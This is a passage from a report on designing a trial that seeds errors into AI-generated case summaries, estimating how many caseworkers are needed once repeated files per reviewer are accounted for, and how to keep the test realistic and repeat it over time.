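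These numbers assume that each seeded file goes to a different caseworker. If one person reviews several, the results are partly repetitive, because careful readers tend to catch more of the errors. The agency must then multiply 152 by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of seeded files per person and r measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1. For example, *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports 244 responses from 61 community health workers but counts them as only 140 to 190 independent ones, which implies an r of about 0.1 to 0.25.

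| Seeded files per caseworker | Files each reads if 1 in 10 is seeded | Caseworkers per screen (r = 0.1) | Caseworkers per screen (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 152 | 152 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 67 |
| 8 | 80 | 33 | 53 |

At 20 minutes a file, the test in the middle row would take each caseworker about 13 hours. Few councils could spare 100 or more people for that long, so several would probably have to run the test together. They would also need many different seeded errors, because with only four, any screen could appear effective if those errors happened to be easy to spot. It seems essential to measure missing facts separately from false statements, because people handle them so differently. This would require about 152 of each before any adjustment for repeated files.

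Putting errors in half the summaries would make the test cheaper, but caseworkers would soon notice and check everything. Even an error rate of one in ten may be higher than they see at work, and people who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual. The agency should therefore treat the catch rate in the test as an upper limit on the rate in ordinary work.

It should also repeat the test after staff have used the tool for several months. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designing trials to detect effects that change as people gain experience with an algorithm. A side-by-side screen might work well in the first week because it is new, then stop working once caseworkers learn to look only at the summary.
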